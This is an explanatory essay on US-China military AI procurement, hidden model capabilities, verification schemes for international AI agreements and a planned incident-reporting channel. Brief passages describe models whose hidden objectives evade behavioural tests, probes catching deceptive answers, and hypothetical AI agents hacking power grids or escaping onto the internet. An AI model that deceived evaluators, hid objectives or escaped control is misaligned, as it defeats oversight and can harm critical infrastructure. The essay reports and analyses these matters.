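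Some of the more recent notices name DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In June a US State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. The official didn't publish a list, and one document can mention a company many times, so the two counts may be compatible. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters.

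A tender that names DeepSeek is weak evidence that the company is helping the army, because anyone can download its models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, and Meta said they had done so without permission. DeepSeek's licence for the original V3 prohibited military use, but a month later the company released R1 under a standard licence with no such rule. The State Department official also alleged that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. To establish this, the US government would need to show contracts, payments or staff working on military projects.

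Other companies have denied similar accusations. When the US government restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, the company said the decision had no factual basis. Later that year, the White House alleged in a memo that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets, and Alibaba called the claim nonsense. Such denials are weak evidence, and the US government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge the accusations.

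### From a tender to a working weapon

A tender shows what a military unit wants. Before soldiers can use the system, a supplier has to win the contract, build the product and get it through testing, and a unit has to adopt it. Outsiders don't know how often each step succeeds, but if each did 70% of the time, only 24% of tenders would lead to equipment in use. An award notice is somewhat stronger evidence because the first step is complete. At the same rates, 34% of awards would lead to equipment in use.

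A military journal article usually shows even less, since an officer or engineer can publish an idea without a budget or a prototype. Claims about prototypes need care too. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. The claim is about speed, but a commander would also need to know how often the assessments were right.

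Chinese military media have reason to exaggerate, because they write to encourage soldiers, please leaders who have made AI a priority, and discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Claims about secret weapons serve all three purposes and are hard to disprove. Some American officers and defence companies also have a reason to repeat these claims uncritically, since a more frightening PLA helps them argue for larger budgets.

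Chinese military experts are often less confident when they write for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles whose authors worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders couldn't trust. These admissions conflict with the official message, although experts seeking research money may exaggerate the problems.

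### Capabilities that nobody announces

Published tenders at least provide some evidence, but a developer can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Outside laboratories can test only the models they can access. Moonshot, for example, says it trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it released.

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's writers imagined three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos. They called the fictional model GLM 6 and attributed it to Z.ai.

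In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights with its usual announcement, and security specialists discover within days that the model can find previously unknown software flaws. Much of the Chinese government learns of this ability at about the same time as foreigners do.

In the second scenario, Z.ai discovers the danger before launch and reports it to the CAC. Ministries and important state companies get the model first so they can fix their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. The public eventually gets a weakened version. Outsiders know GLM 6 exists but can't measure the version the ministries use.

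In the third, regulators require developers to report major updates and give the state exclusive access. Government bodies, including the military, receive the real GLM 6, while Z.ai releases a deliberately weakened model to everyone else. The company keeps publishing research and releasing ordinary products. Foreign governments hear rumours, then see more cyberattacks on countries with poor defences, but can't be sure of the cause.

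All of Z.ai's public test scores in the third scenario could be accurate. CAISI could download the weakened model and reproduce the scores without learning what the Chinese government had. The claims would be incomplete, and nobody can test for that by running the published weights.

The writers disagreed about how likely the secret scenario was. Three put the chance at between 10% and 20%. One doubted that the Party would expect state control to produce better models than private companies had, and another pointed out that Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 with no sign of official interference. Irene Zhang considered secrecy the most likely outcome, at 45%. She cited China's history of hidden strategic projects, including the early nuclear programme and whole industrial cities in remote areas.

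Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing power China has, and satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would draw roughly 3 megawatts with cooling, which is ordinary for a data centre. Researchers are harder to hide because China has few leading ones in AI, many of them know one another, and colleagues abroad might notice if several stopped publishing at once.

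American companies also withhold models from the public, and Chinese observers can't see what US intelligence agencies do with them. Anthropic announced Mythos before restricting it, so the world knew the ability existed. Z.ai similarly launched GLM-5.4 but held back the weights. Neither case shows that a government would be equally open about a model it considered a weapon.

### Ways to check a promise about training

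To find a secret training run, a foreign government would have to look for the chips, the electricity and the people involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments could do this by agreement. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at MIRI, a campaign group, so they have an interest in showing that governments can enforce limits on AI. But they also say that most of their methods need years of development.

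Inspectors would start by finding the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This could begin immediately if the host country let them in. Alternatively, they could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to coded messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner could defeat this method by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies and putting it in a different machine.

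Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while a developer can spread its training over many sites. Chips are already being smuggled, which would complicate the initial count of chips because a government might not know about all those in its country.

Inspectors would then check how each data centre used its chips. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the operator can account for nearly all of them, too few remain for a forbidden training run. The share that must be accounted for depends on the size of run the rule forbids. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, which is about 3% of the annual total for a 10,000-chip site, so inspectors who had verified about 97% of the hours could still miss a run of that size. A rule that applied only to runs at least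 20 times as large would be much easier to check.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for sending answers to users, but too slow for efficient training across many groups, which have to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the developer's code.

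Governments might also want to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. The tester has to know it has been given the real model, and the owner has to know the tester can't steal it. Some modern chips have a sealed area that runs only software both sides have approved, which could help with both problems. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined attack by a state.

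*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even an honest test of the right model may not reveal a hidden objective, because a model with one may behave in tests exactly like a model without one. Evaluators can learn more by examining the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments the paper cites, this method caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

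Those error rates would still cause trouble in an international dispute. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and evaluators check 100,000 answers. At the lower detection rate, they would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten of their accusations would be right. Evaluators also need the model's weights for this work, and Chinese testers don't have them for Claude or GPT.

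### A proposal with six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed, sets out the most detailed scheme. It covers activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Suppose China and the United States agreed to test whether each model trained on that scale could help with weapons before releasing it widely. Each country would have to show that its declared training runs followed the rule and that it had no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own.

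The first layer is inside the chip, where security features would record the programs it ran. Inspectors would compare this record with what the operator had declared. They could discover, for instance, that chips listed as answering customers' questions had been training a model.

For the second layer, engineers from both countries would approve devices that copy the data passing between chips. If the traffic didn't match the declared work, the operator would have to explain it. These devices wouldn't depend on the chipmaker's honesty.

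In the third layer, sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then check whether all the declared work would have used about as much electricity as the sensors recorded. Surplus electricity use could point to hidden work. Re-running samples also guards against false records. If an operator had falsified 5% of its records and inspectors re-ran 60 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

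The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblowers could report a secret site or a false declaration. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for contradictions in their accounts. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit sources and track chip purchases, as they already do for other weapons programmes.

| Layer | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
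| Features inside chips | Very high if the maker or a hacker can read the records | Basic versions are common, but secure ones may require new chips |
| Devices on the network | High, because the traffic can reveal the model and its data | Engineers still have to build and test them; some could be added to existing chips |
| Power sensors and re-run samples | Low for power readings, higher for samples of code and data | Needs trusted computers and more research |
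| Whistleblowers | Limited if reports are narrow and stay private | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff may give away unrelated secrets | Could start soon, but reliable lie detection doesn't exist |
| Intelligence agencies | The target has no say in what they collect | In use for other weapons |

The six layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently of the others, a violation would escape all six one time in 64. If the three technical layers always failed together because of a shared flaw, and the three human ones did so because the workforce was loyal, it would escape one time in four. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but states would need to test that claim by trying to defeat the layers in trials.

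The human layers, such as whistleblowing and inspections, are the most practical for now. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests giving whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer would take a much bigger risk than an American banker, which is why asylum matters. Scher also recommends inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them at any site in a member country, but no government has ever requested one.

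Scher's paper also shows that counting chips can't catch research that needs only a few of them. He cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the technical innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors could not find every group of eight chips in the world. Governments could therefore hope to verify a limit on large training runs, but would have to rely mostly on people to discover forbidden research.

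### Why military promises are harder to check

Counting chips would not help verify the Lima understanding, because a program that could order a nuclear strike might run on a single computer. To confirm that a person decides whether to launch, foreign inspectors would need to see the launch procedures, which no nuclear power would show them. Limits on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an engineer can remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave.

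Governments could still make more limited promises that are easier to check. They could promise to keep a record each time a weapon system sent a request for permission to fire, and to hand over the records after an incident. They could also agree not to deploy certain large autonomous vehicles near a border, and satellites and patrols could spot violations. Intelligence agencies would have to do most of the remaining checking, as they did with the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

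Verification would also require each country to accept the checks it wants to impose on the other. If American inspectors visited Alibaba's data centres, Chinese inspectors would expect to visit OpenAI's. Chinese officials have already shown that they are suspicious of American monitoring technology. In July 2025, after US lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door. Nvidia denied that it did. American officials would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device from Huawei.

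Neither government seems ready for such checks. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Given American export controls, they would have reason to suspect that Washington would use an inventory of their chips to find and cut off their suppliers.

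### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the leaders agreed on that term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

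Neither the dialogue nor the channel provides for verification. The published terms don't give either country the right to inspect a data centre, test a model or see incident records. They also don't specify what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. The investor Stephen Wu raises both questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The next exchange was due in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent, who had negotiated the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he talked about the military agreement instead. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted more communication and coordination on AI risks, but it mentioned neither the dialogue nor the channel. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported that the channel had started working. Trump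 and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Much of the work still to be done on a US-China AI incident channel is domestic. Paul Triolo, who took part in the Asia Society's visit to Shanghai, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on, and to assign technical staff. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

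A communication channel also helps only if officials answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that engineers use every month for minor incidents might be more reliable in a crisis than one that officials save for emergencies.

A message through the channel could also be hard to believe. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would call it an accident whether it had lost control of the agents or ordered the attack. If it had lost control, it could hand over the agents' logs as evidence, but these might reveal how its models work or which weaknesses the agents had exploited.

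Some messages require much less trust. If Chinese officials warned that an AI agent had escaped and listed the internet addresses it was using, American engineers could look for it within minutes and block it. The two governments could begin with such warnings before they agree on any inspections.
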